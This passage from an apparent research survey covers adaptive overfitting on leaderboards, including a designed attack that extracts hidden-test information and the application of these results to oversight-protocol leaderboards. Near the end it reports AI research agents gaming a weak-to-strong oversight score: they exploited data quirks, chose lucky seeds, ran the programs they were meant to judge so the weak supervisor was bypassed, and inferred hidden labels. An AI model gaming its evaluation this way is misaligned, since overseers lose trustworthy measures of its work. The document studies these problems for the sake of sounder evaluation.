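The main theorem gives the number of test questions an organiser needs in the worst case, for a small fixed error and a small fixed probability of failure:

- For any fixed number of columns, it grows like log k.
- Once the number of columns is at least a constant times log k, it grows like √k.

Between the two cases, the number of questions needed rises exponentially with the number of columns. About √k questions are enough to score all k submissions accurately if noise is added to the reported scores, so an organiser with enough columns to need that many questions saves little by reporting only the best score.

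The proof shows how a designer could extract information that the Ladder would have withheld. Suppose the designer wants to know how often a random list of answers is right on the hidden questions. The designer prepares a long sequence of separated profiles and the weighting under which each one wins, then builds a submission whose profile is the next in the sequence, shifted slightly in every column by an amount that depends on the unknown accuracy. Because the shift is small compared with the margin, the submission takes the lead under its weighting whatever the accuracy is. The organiser therefore reports this submission's loss as the best, and the designer subtracts the known part to recover the accuracy.

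The designer can repeat this until the sequence runs out, choosing each new list based on earlier answers. If the sequence has k profiles, the leaderboard has answered k adaptive queries, which takes on the order of √k questions by Steinke and Ullman's lower bound.

Publishing only the winner's name does not remove the √k penalty. The designer can submit two entries with the same starting profile, one shifted by the unknown accuracy and the other by a known amount. The winner's name shows which shift is better, and each repeat with new profiles halves the range in which the unknown value can lie.

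Allouah and Duchi also simulated this attack with 2,000 questions and 4,096 submissions. With 36 columns, the designer could see how lucky each of 4,095 random predictors had been. At the 90th percentile of 1,000 runs, the leaderboard's error was more than four times as large as with a single fixed weighting.

### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

The simulation used invented profiles, so Allouah and Duchi also ran tests on archived results from four real benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two models with complementary strengths and built thousands of random routers. A router is a rule that sends each question to one of the two models, and here a coin toss made in advance picks the model. The archive contains both models' scores on every question, so they could score the routers without running the models again. On average, a random router performs midway between the two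 models.

The attacker submitted the same routers under two release rules. Under the first, the leaderboard published a new overall score only when a router set a record. Under the second, it published a router's full profile if no earlier submission was at least as good in every column and better in at least one. The attacker then built a final router that followed a majority vote, taken among the record-setters under the first rule and among the released routers that beat the midpoint of the two models under the second.

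Each benchmark had 250 trials. Each trial made a new split of the questions into a reused set and a held-out set twice as large, then ranked the final router against the genuine models on both sets to check whether it was a false winner.

| Benchmark | Columns | Reused questions | Submissions | False winners, profiles released | False winners, records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 32,768 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
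| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 2,048 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 32,768 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 32,768 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on held-out questions in any trial. The two release rules gave such different results because they revealed very different amounts of information. On HELM Capabilities, the leaderboard released only about two record scores per trial under the first rule, but about 1,018 random routers' profiles under the second. On HELM Lite, it released almost no record scores under the first rule and nearly 13,000 profiles under the second.

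The attack with profiles seems to have failed only because the attacker had no starting point. The attacker needed to see both original models' profiles to calculate the midpoint, and the share of trials in which both were visible matches the false-winner rate on all four benchmarks. The table's last column also shows that a single score was enough to produce a false winner in three-quarters of trials on LiveBench, which had only 204 reused questions.

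Requiring a minimum improvement helped, though less when the leaderboard released profiles. Allouah and Duchi required each released submission to beat all earlier ones by more than half a percentage point. A profile had to do so under at least one weighting, and a single score under the fixed weighting. On HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with profiles and 8.4% with single-score records. Larger margins reduced it further but also held back real improvements. On three of the four benchmarks, the published best score under the profile rule became less accurate again at large margins.

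This was a deliberate attack that relied on thousands of coin tosses, which is not how people improve models, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. The reassuring record of reused benchmarks, which *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* also notes, comes largely from leaderboards with one main score. To find out whether it extends to leaderboards with several scores, someone would have to trace which comparisons guided each later model and then test the gains on fresh data.

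The number of submissions is somewhat realistic, though. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the organisers of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest, who had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

A real competition with several scores offers some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) finds that public scores predicted hidden ones fairly well in the planning track, with a correlation of 0.69. In the execution track the correlation was −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That track had only 13 teams and five distinct public scores, so coarse scoring and chance could explain the result without any overfitting. Equal weights would also have changed the competition's winner.

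### Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi's remedy, Frontier Ladder, extends the approach of Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, who added noise to the single-score Ladder. The organiser keeps a set of released profiles and does the following with each submission:

1. Compute its profile on the hidden test.
2. Find the permitted weighting under which it improves most on the released set.
3. Compare that improvement with a threshold, adding noise to the comparison.
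4. If the improvement is too small, release nothing new. Otherwise, add noise to the whole profile and put it in the released set.
5. Answer the user's request from the released set.

The second step has to cover every permitted weighting, because a submission that is useless to the current user may be the best one for a later user. Suppose the set contains the profile (0, 1) and (1, 0) is submitted. The new profile is no improvement for a user who cares only about the first column, but it is the largest possible improvement for one who cares only about the second.

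Frontier capacity limits how many profiles the organiser ever has to release, so the noise can be small when capacity is small. But greater accuracy takes many more questions when there are several columns. With d columns and a target error of ε, the number of questions the guarantee requires grows roughly like 1/ε^(d/2+2). Halving the error takes about 6 times as many questions with one column, 32 times as many with six and 128 times as many with ten.

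The paper's general bound on capacity also has large constants. For two columns and a target error of 5 points, the bound is about 640,000, so an organiser who relied on it would have to choose the noise as if every submission might lead under some weighting. With many columns, it is better to ignore the geometry and publish the best weighted score with noise added, which takes about √k questions at a fixed accuracy. The benchmark experiments tested a minimum-improvement rule like Frontier Ladder's but did not add noise.

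### A leaderboard with six tasks and five opponents

No one has tested these results on an oversight leaderboard, so applying them to one is inference. Suppose a leaderboard has six tasks with 100 questions each, and every protocol faces five opponents on every question. The leaderboard then has 30 columns, one for each pairing of task and opponent, with 600 questions and 3,000 verdicts per protocol.

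Chance alone makes the separate columns much less reliable than the average. For fifty protocols fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bound of 8.0 points for the overall averages, but 23.5 points for all 30 columns at once. A protocol that leads in one column, such as contract disputes against one deceiver, may have been lucky.

Designers also learn more from the columns. Leakage can be measured in bits, as *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) does. One exact average over 3,000 verdicts takes about 12 bits to record, while 30 separate scores out of 100 take about 200. If the leaderboard published all 30 scores for every submission, designers would again see exact scores, without the Ladder's protection. On 600 questions with two possible answers, the majority vote could then gain about 9 points from 50 submissions and 18 points from 200.

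Publishing only improvements would limit the damage if users compared one column at a time. At a margin of 5 points, frontier capacity would be 601, compared with 21 for a single score. The number of questions needed to allow for adaptation grows roughly with the square root of capacity, so the organiser might need about five times as many.

If users could choose any weighting, the limit would be much weaker. Allouah and Duchi's proof turns a set of binary codewords into separated profiles, and their simulation needed 36 columns partly because it found its codewords by a simple search. The extended Golay code, a standard error-correcting code, has 4,096 words of 24 bits, any two of which differ in at least eight places. With this code, their formula gives 4,096 profiles on only 25 columns, and each profile leads by at least 2.7 points under its own weighting. In the worst case, thirty columns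 could therefore let each of 4,096 submissions lead under some weighting.

Real designers cannot choose a protocol's scores freely. A change that makes the judge read more carefully would probably help against all five opponents, and if most columns rise and fall together, only a few submissions can rank first, however the columns are weighted. The LMArena data suggest that scores do move together, since even the topic that Jung and colleagues found most unusual had a correlation of 0.60 with the overall ranking. A leaderboard with thirty columns might therefore behave more like one with three or four.

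A cost column could undo some of this protection, because designers control cost directly. Suppose the leaderboard publishes every undominated profile, and a designer submits a debate protocol with a limit of 300 words per speech, then 299, then 298. If each version has a lower cost than all earlier entries, none of them can dominate it, so the leaderboard has to publish its accuracy, however poor. The designer can change the judge's instructions each time and learn how each change affects accuracy. Requiring a minimum improvement would make this harder, because cutting one word would no longer be enough to get a version published.

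## What happened to benchmarks that were reused for years

The worst cases in the theory involve someone who tries to extract information from a leaderboard. Most people who use a benchmark only want to build a better model. Several groups have measured how much these users overfit, and found surprisingly little overfitting on the benchmarks of the 2010s. But most of those tests had thousands of questions, and the explanations for this result don't carry over well to an oversight leaderboard.

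### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

For about ten years, much of the research on image recognition relied on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Developers commonly tuned their models directly on the test images. To find out how this had affected the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals and hired online workers to label them. For CIFAR-10, they drew on the original image collection, and two graduate students on the team labelled the images in place of the original labellers. The new ImageNet set contained 10,000 images, and the new CIFAR-10 set contained 2,000.

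Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%.

Such a fall has three possible causes: adaptive overfitting to the old images, chance in the choice of new ones, and a distribution shift between the two sets. Chance could account for only about one point on ImageNet. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning, so if overfitting had caused the fall, they should have lost the most. In fact they lost less. The old and new accuracies, in percent, lay close to a straight line:

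- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A CIFAR-10 model that scored 90% on the old images would get about 79% on the new ones, and a model that scored 95% would get about 88%. A gain of 5 points on the old test corresponded to a gain of more than 8 points on the new one. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, point out that methods older than ImageNet lost a similar amount of accuracy, although nobody could have tuned them on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues suspect that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, the models got almost exactly their original ImageNet scores.

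The rankings hardly changed between the old and new images. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, and ResNet-152, a widely used ImageNet model, stayed 21st. On ImageNet, the first-placed model fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first. The old leader was technically a false winner, but the swap could easily be chance, because the two models were within 0.4 points of each other on the old images and both got 72.2% on the new ones.

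### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Building a new test set nearly always introduces some distribution shift. Kaggle's competitions mostly avoid this problem by randomly splitting each test set into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every case without knowing which part it belongs to. They see only their public scores until the competition ends, when the private scores decide the winner. A gap between the two scores that is too large to be due to chance is a sign of adaptive overfitting.

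*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little or no sign of substantial overfitting. In the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, with up to 35,247 submissions, the two scores rose together.

They also looked separately at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting is most likely. The clearest case among the four was the Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge, where the public score was about one point too high. Contestants made 24,532 submissions, which were scored on 59,657 public cases. If each case had two possible answers, Blum and Hardt's majority vote could gain about 20 points from that many submissions. Contestants probably gained so little partly because the submissions came from many teams,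 and each team could match scores to predictions only for its own entries.

There was some overfitting, though. For each submission, Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the four competitions, particularly among the top entries. The test sets were so large that even a tiny gap would be statistically significant, so the overfitting may have been very small.

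Among the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had much larger gaps between public and private scores than the rest. In one, the split between public and private cases wasn't random. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A third had 90 public cases, and the last two had 209 and 100 private cases. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five as outliers, because small tests give noisy scores and make it easier to work out which cases are public. They suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

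By that standard, the 2025 oversight benchmark, with 100 questions, is among the outliers, so we can infer little about it from the reassuring result for large competitions. The study also compared scores and left out changes in rank, because chance alone can reorder closely matched entries.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025), a more recent analysis of Kaggle's first 15 years, found that a contestant's public and private scores typically differed by 5 to 10% of the range of public scores. This figure isn't comparable with the one-point gap in the Allstate competition, because it includes chance differences in both directions and depends on how widely the scores were spread. One of the largest gaps came from a brain tumour contest with only about 310 samples, where the scores were almost indistinguishable from random guessing.

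### Competitions where the leader fell

Even when public and private scores agree well on average, the top entries can drop in rank, as happened in a 2014 Kaggle contest to pick out Higgs boson decays from simulated particle collisions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin, 2020) reports that the team in first place on the public leaderboard fell to eighth on the private one. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Its results showed a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data. The winner, Gabor Melis, credited his success to nested cross-validation, in which a contestant repeatedly chooses settings on some of the training data and checks them on the rest.

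This happened even though the organisers had held back more than 500,000 collisions for testing. The score depended mainly on the small share of collisions that a model selected as likely Higgs decays, so the test was effectively much smaller than it looked. An oversight leaderboard that ranked protocols by their worst ASD would have the same weakness, because a few questions would decide the result.

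The leader also slipped on MS MARCO, a Microsoft benchmark for search engines. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021) report in *MS MARCO* that every entrant ran 45 private queries in addition to the 5,793 that determined the public score. To check whether the leader had been lucky, they resampled the public queries 1,000 times, and it came first in 91% of the trials. On the private queries, its average rank under resampling was third or fourth, depending on the metric, and fifth or sixth with a more thorough set of relevance labels.

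Craswell and colleagues doubt that overfitting explains this. Each group could submit only twice a month, and the leader's institution had submitted just twice in all, compared with 12 times for the busiest. With only 45 queries, chance could also explain much of the change, and some rival systems may have trained on labels similar to the more thorough ones. But they do see a risk that overfitting spreads between groups, because teams share code and combine methods that did well on the same queries. A team can inherit overfitting this way even if it has submitted only twice, so counting each team's submissions would understate how much designers have adapted to the test. Resampling cannot detect this kind of overfitting either, because it reuses the same queries.

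In the M5 Forecasting competition, where contestants predicted daily sales at Walmart, the main problem was a distribution shift. Bönisch and Losaria report that many leading teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because they expected sales to rise in June, as in earlier years. This improved their public scores, but sales didn't rise in the private period. Some of the public top 100 fell sharply, while some teams that had avoided the multiplier gained 1,000 to 5,000 places. The multiplier may well have captured a real trend in the public period, in which case it would also have improved scores on fresh data from the same weeks. Designers who tune an oversight protocol to one group of deceivers could make the same mistake.

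### Similar models make similar mistakes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why heavily reused benchmarks held up so well. One is that the many models tested on them were similar to one another. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong about the same image. The pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if the models had made their mistakes independently.

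If two models nearly always succeed and fail on the same examples, testing the second adds little chance of a lucky score. Mania and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for 20 models from an automated search on CIFAR-10. The models agreed on 97.5% of images, so a developer could test about ten times as many models like these as the standard bound allows, at the same risk of a misleading score.

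Even a tenfold reduction in the effective number of protocols doesn't help much on a small test. If fifty similar protocols tested on 100 questions carried the same risk of overfitting as five independent ones, the error bound from Hoeffding's inequality would fall only from 19.5 percentage points to 16.3.

Oversight protocols may also differ from one another more than image models do. Debate, consultancy and a logic solver give the judge very different things to read, although the shared judge may still fail on the same hard questions. Successive versions of a single protocol would probably be much more similar.

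A noisy judge makes protocols' results less similar. Suppose the judge is always right on 80 of 100 questions and guesses at random between two answers on the other 20. Two runs of the same protocol would then agree on only 90 questions on average. Mania and colleagues leave open whether their result holds beyond image classification, and apparently no one has measured this similarity for oversight protocols.

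### Many possible answers

Feldman and colleagues proved that tests with more possible answers are harder to overfit, which is another explanation but can't explain much of the record. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, compared with ImageNet's 1,000, and developers had probably tuned on it more heavily, yet Recht and colleagues found no sign that its models had overfitted more. Roelofs and colleagues also found that 40 Kaggle competitions scored by AUC, a measure normally used when there are only two classes, had similar results to the rest of Kaggle.

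A good model can also remove much of the protection that comes from having many possible answers. In their most effective attack on ImageNet, Feldman and colleagues used an existing model to narrow the categories for each image to the most likely ones. With only two candidates left, overfitting became about as easy as on a two-answer test. An oversight leaderboard with two-answer questions would lack this protection.

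### Developers who use little of the feedback

Real developers may also forget or ignore most of what a leaderboard tells them. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, turned this idea into mathematics. Their main example is an analyst with a recency bias, who gives older results less weight at every step. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old information survives each step. After t rounds of feedback on n test questions, with d scores released in each round, the error is at most roughly

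√( K · d · log t / n ), where K = log(1/(1−λ)) / log(1/λ)

For a fixed λ below 1, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for entries fixed in advance. A better memory increases the error through K, which is 1 when half the old information survives each step, about 22 when 90% survives and about 460 when 99% does. Zrnic and Hardt also prove a similar guarantee for an analyst with an anchoring bias, who gives new results less and less weight.

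These are assumptions about how people behave, and nobody has measured λ for real developers. Arora and Zhang object that the hypothesis seems untestable and offers no way to detect overfitting. An oversight designer may well forget last month's scores, but software can easily store every score and transcript and search them before each new submission. Under the formula, publishing thirty columns of scores instead of one multiplies the error by √30, or about 5.5, for a given K.

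A noisy judge might reduce overfitting, much like noise the organiser adds on purpose, unless designers can rerun a protocol often enough to average the noise out.

### Methods with short descriptions

Arora and Zhang's explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. They apply the counting argument behind Dwork and colleagues' description-length bound to the model itself. A model that takes b bits to describe can overfit n questions by at most about √(b/n). Researchers had usually considered this bound useless because describing a neural network's millions of parameters takes so many bits. Arora and Zhang count only the bits in the instructions needed to train an equally good network from scratch.

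"Rip van Winkle's Razor" measures how long a description a referee would need to reproduce a result, if the referee knew everything discovered before the test set existed and nothing discovered since. "Train with momentum 0.9" takes few bits because momentum is older than ImageNet. The description must include a full explanation of batch normalization, because that technique came later and may have become popular partly by doing well on tests like ImageNet.

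By this count, ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how one measures English text and whether the referee already knows about AlexNet, an earlier model. The correct category was missing from the model's top five guesses for 4.5% of the test images. The formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error rate is at most 7.4% with the shortest description, or 9.5% with the longest. These bounds are loose, but they rule out severe overfitting.

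The guarantee depends heavily on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. One of Arora and Zhang's two methods counts ten bits for each English word, so 426 bits would cover only about 43 words of instructions to a judge. Suppose a protocol with a description of that length gives the wrong verdict on 20% of the test questions. Their formula then puts these limits on its true error rate:

| Test questions | Highest true error rate |
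|---|---|
| 50,000 | 25% |
| 5,000 | 37% |
| 500 | 71% |

With 500 questions, the guarantee is useless, because tossing a coin would be wrong only 50% of the time.

Some parts of a protocol would add very little to the count. A referee who fell asleep in 2025 would already know debate, which dates from 2018, and would need only its name and the number of rounds. But if a designer had chosen the judge's instructions because they scored well, the referee would need the exact text. This suggests that a well-known protocol with few adjustments deserves more trust than a heavily tuned one with the same score, although the formula can't give a useful margin for either on a few hundred questions.

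### Language models and private testing

Much of the reassuring evidence comes from models that developers trained for one task on a known training set. Language models have brought different problems, and the best-documented case is LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a handful of companies could test several versions of a model privately, publish the best score and withdraw the others. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level by chance.

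New votes on the released model should gradually remove this error, but Singh and colleagues also found a problem that would be harder to correct. The leaderboard's rules gave some companies much more data on users' questions and votes than they gave others. Singh and colleagues estimate that even limited extra data could improve a model's results by up to 112% in relative terms on ArenaHard, a test set of similar questions. The models had become better at what Arena's users ask and like. Because this improvement extends to fresh questions of the same kind, it isn't adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than performance on long tasks with real consequences.

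Both problems could affect an oversight leaderboard. A team could try 27 versions of a protocol in private and report only one. Designers could also learn a fixed judge's biases, such as favoring whichever debater quotes more numbers. A protocol that exploited this bias would still score high on new questions with the same judge, so a sealed set of questions wouldn't expose the problem, but testing the protocol with a different judge might.

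Contamination may now be a bigger problem than overfitting. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle (2025) accept that reuse did little harm to the older benchmarks, a finding they say surprised them. But every major language model they had tested had detailed knowledge of the contents of Kaggle's standard test sets. They recommend treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Taken literally, this rule would let an oversight leaderboard use its questions only once if the judge or the debaters ran on another company's servers.

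Sculley and colleagues also warn that artificially generated data often contains accidental clues. The organisers of a contest to find signs of extraterrestrial life added artificial signals to real radio recordings, and a tiny difference in numerical precision was enough to tell the two apart. If the model-written wrong answers in the 2025 oversight benchmark share a stylistic habit, a protocol could score well by pointing the judge to it, without helping the judge follow the argument.

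### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks remain useful because their rankings hold up even when their scores do not. He argues this in an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which introduces his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and ImageNet's ranking carries over to many other data sets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a data set the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

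This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know which protocol to develop further. But ImageNot retrained every design on the new data, so each one could adapt. An oversight protocol with instructions carefully worded for one judge could not adapt if an organiser simply ran it on a new task. A fairer comparison with ImageNot would let designers retune every protocol for the new task before the organiser ranked them again.

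Hardt himself doubts that language-model benchmarks will be as stable. Nobody outside a company knows what its model was trained on, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material like the test. He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. He also points out that adding weak models to a multi-task ranking can reorder the leaders, an instability he had studied with Zhang.

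He is most concerned that people are running out of ways to check the most capable models. Using other models as judges doesn't solve this, because they favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct some of the bias with a small number of human labels. But when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

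An oversight leaderboard can avoid this last problem if its organisers know the right answers, because they can then check the judge's verdicts directly. But this restricts the test to questions people can already answer or verify, while oversight protocols are meant to help with questions they can't.

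## What AI research agents do to a fixed score

Human developers forget old scores, work slowly and submit only occasionally, which may help explain why the benchmarks of the 2010s held up so well. AI research agents don't have these limits. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs an experiment, reads the score and decides what to try next. It can do this hundreds of times in a few days and keep a complete record of what it has tried. Agents are also cheap, at about $22 an hour each, including computing, in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong study. Competitors on an oversight leaderboard would have good reason to use them, because much of the work consists of rewording a judge's instructions and running the test again.

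Agents also allow experiments that nobody could run on people. An experimenter can restart an agent with an empty memory, change only the feedback it gets, and compare the results. We can't make a human researcher forget the test set, or repeat ten years of ImageNet research with less precise scores.

### Squeezing a method into 32 tokens

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu ran experiments of this kind to test Arora and Zhang's explanation that successful methods overfit little because they are simple to describe. They gave Claude Opus agents eight machine learning problems, including predicting income from census answers, classifying photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and training a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer. For each problem, the agent saw its scores on a validation set but never saw an equally large holdout set.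 The smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples.

The experiment had four steps:

1. A search agent tried out models for up to several hundred rounds and received the validation score of each.
2. Whenever a model set a record, a second agent read the full log and described the method in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.
3. A fresh agent received only this description and the training data, and built its own model.
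4. The researchers compared the fresh agent's validation score with the search agent's.

If a record depended on quirks of the validation set, a fresh agent given only a description of a couple of dozen words should not be able to match it. But fresh agents came within 5% of the record, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases, and the result was the same for both description lengths. All three failures were on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the short descriptions left out too much detail. In a separate test on a language model with about 30 non-standard design choices, descriptions still worked at 16 tokens but not at 8. Fresh agents with no description did only about as well as the search agent's first attempt, so the descriptions did carry useful information.

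In a second experiment, the agents saw no scores and learned only whether each submission had beaten the best so far, which is less information than the original Ladder gives. Their holdout results were as good as before or slightly better on all eight problems. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, so knowing whether a change helped is enough to guide them.

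Counting the possible histories of such feedback also gives a bound on each record's error. With at most 50 submissions, at most seven records and 5,000 validation examples, the first record is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh within 4.7, with 95% confidence that all seven bounds hold at once. A tighter formula for classification gave bounds of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification problems, some of which had larger validation sets. The validation and holdout scores actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points.

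The guarantee for short descriptions is much weaker than the experimental result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 possible 32-token descriptions, so the formula allows an error of about 20 points even with 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues point out that real descriptions come from a far smaller set of familiar choices, but they don't have a good way to count that set.

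The experiment may also miss some overfitting. Arora and Zhang's imaginary referee knows nothing discovered since the test set appeared, but a fresh Claude agent was probably trained on years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For these two problems, the validation set and the holdout were halves of the same public test set. If researchers had already fitted their standard recipes to that test set, both halves would be affected equally and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. The results therefore measure only the overfitting the agents added during their own runs, which was very little. Bertran and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on data collected after the model's training.

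### When the designer can open the test

The same agents overfitted badly in a stress test. The researchers let them open the validation examples and read the correct labels, and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs. For several problems, the researchers also made the validation set much smaller, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels that an agent could memorise to improve its validation score. For 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, in relative terms. On every problem, agents found ways to train on the validation examples.

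With 128-token descriptions, fresh agents trying to reproduce the results fell clearly short of the validation score in all 38 cases with a large gap, and in 6 of the 64 cases without one. Failure to reproduce a result is therefore a fairly good warning sign of overfitting, at least when the overfitting is this blatant.

The stress test gave agents full access and pushed them to maximise the score at the same time, so we can't tell how they would behave with full access alone. But they needed that access to train on the validation examples. The 2025 oversight benchmark gives designers similar access to its questions and correct answers. An oversight protocol usually has no model to train, but a designer could still write hints for particular questions into the judge's instructions.

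*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) reports a similar result from tests of tools that automatically improve an agent. One tool, GEPA, reads records of an agent's attempts and rewrites its prompt, much as a designer might rewrite a judge's instructions. GEPA had 200 attempts to improve an agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of problems that agents solve by typing computer commands. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, mostly lessons about particular tasks. The pass rate on the 12 tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On a larger set of 22 tasks that included the original 12, the tuned agent passed 54.5%, compared with 56.8% for the untuned agent.

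These percentages come from very few trials. Each agent tried each task twice, so on the larger set the tuned agent succeeded 24 times out of 44 and the untuned one 25 times. Subtracting the original tasks leaves 7 successes out of 20 on the new tasks for the tuned agent and 10 for the untuned one, a difference that could easily be chance. The prompt is better evidence of overfitting than the scores. A fresh agent working from a 32-token summary could hardly make use of 100 lines of task-specific lessons.

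The ranking of the tools was also unstable. Meta Harness, which edits the code around the model, made general repairs. It scored 66.6% on the 12 tasks, behind GEPA, but 68.2% on the 22 tasks, well ahead of GEPA. After both tools were tuned again on all 22 tasks, GEPA led by 72.7% to 59.1%. A third tool came first at every stage, but Wang and colleagues work for the company that makes it. That tool rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do, and they think this also filters out narrow tricks.

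### Agents on an oversight problem

The weak-to-strong study by Wen and colleagues is the closest anyone has come to testing agents on an oversight problem, because the weak model stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Its score, the performance gap recovered, is calculated like this:

PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (fully supervised score − weak model's score)

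If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Both models were small enough to train in under two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 agent-hours over five days, sharing findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

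The agents had no labels on their own machines, but Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 therefore comes from data the agents had already used for feedback. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to checking mathematics and checking code, and allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, gives these results:

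| Method | Chat (used for search) | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | not given | 0.75 | made performance worse |

The best method's score halved on code but was still about twice that of the best human-tuned method. Ranking it first on a leaderboard would have been correct, even though its score there was a poor guide to its performance on code. The second method relied on the strong model's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate on code than on mathematics. This looks more like distribution shift than overfitting to particular test examples, and testing on fresh chat data would probably not have revealed the problem.

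The agents' work gave no clear benefit at production scale. Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, and it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may never have been tested this way. The researchers suspect the trial failed because their way of reading the model's preferences was too simple. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

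### Gaming the scorer

Some of the agents raised their scores without solving the problem. They found accidental patterns in the data. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct. They also trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest and built the next generation on it. One agent ran the programs it was supposed to be judging, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary. Others used changes in the score to work out a few of the hidden labels. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but they had not predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others.

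Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any limit they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully. They don't publish the rates of gaming under different limits, so this is more a report of their experience than a measured result.

Statistical theory only partly explains the finding. The threshold of around forty submissions, where error from adaptive reuse can exceed chance error, applies to fitting the chance features of one sample. Choosing lucky seeds is this kind of overfitting and takes many scores, but confirming that the most common answer is usually right may take only one or two. Such a pattern can also hold throughout a data set. In the weak-to-strong study, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code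 data also did well on separate, harder test questions from those fields.

A model wrote the wrong answers in the 2025 oversight benchmark, and any stylistic habit in them would be a pattern of the same kind. Exploiting that habit would still work on thousands of new questions if the same model wrote their wrong answers.

### One benchmark or several

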